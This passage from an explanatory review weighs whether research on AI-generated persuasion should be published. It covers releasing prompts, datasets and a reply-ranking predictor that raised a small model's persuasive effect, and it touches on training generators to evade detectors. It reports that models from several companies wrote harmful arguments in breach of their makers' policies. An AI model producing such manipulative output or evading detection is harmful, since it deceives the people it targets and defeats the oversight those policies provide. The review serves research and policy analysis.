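Modzelewski and colleagues released everything for Persuaficial, including the code, the texts and all the prompts, citing transparency and reproducibility. The licence lets anyone reuse the dataset if they give credit. Their ethics statement does not discuss misuse, although they say concern about propaganda and manipulation motivated the study.

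The best argument for publishing the prompts is that they are simple. In their short form, each is two to four sentences in plain language, and anyone who wants a more persuasive text could write something similar in a minute. Keeping them secret would hardly delay a propagandist. Publishing them lets other people find problems, such as the technique group missing from the prompt for intensified rewriting. The texts are useful too, because researchers can run newer detectors on them or have people who don't know their origin relabel them.

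Releasing the texts carries more risk than releasing the prompts, because a collection of subtle persuasion could help somebody train a model to avoid detection. Most of the texts concern old news, so they would be of little use in a current campaign. A published detector can also help somebody train a model to avoid detection, as the team that trained its advertisement generator against its own detector showed, so Huang and McKeown's release of their detectors carried some risk too.

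*When Agents Persuade* includes its prompts in the appendix but offers its fine-tuning dataset only on request. The researchers argue that the study gives malicious users little extra help, because the experiment was easy to carry out. Sharing on request lets them see who wants the data, but it slows down anyone who wants to check the results, and it works only as long as the researchers keep answering requests.

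The decision to publish should depend mostly on how much work a release would save someone with bad intentions. A short prompt saves almost none, but a model trained for persuasion could save a great deal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes a second model trained to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. With its help, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop moved opinion about 9 points instead of 6, which matched a version of GPT-4o from 2024. Building the predictor took more than 56,000 conversations with real people, so the case for withholding such a predictor is much stronger than the case for withholding Persuaficial's prompts.

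By the same test, the case for withholding the PropaNews generator has weakened since 2022. Later datasets show that a general-purpose model can now alter a news article and add a propaganda technique from a few instructions.

### Rules on manipulative output

The European Union's AI Act restricts some manipulation but does not ban persuasive text. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", so it would hardly cover an exaggerated petition about library hours. *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Act's transparency duties took effect in August 2026. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) says these duties require companies that make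 or use AI to label content that looks authentic but is not. The requirement depends on how the content was produced, not on whether it manipulates anyone. Labels may also do little to weaken persuasion, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. AI companies also set their own limits. Kowal and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the harmful arguments in their tests clearly broke the policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had written many of them anyway.
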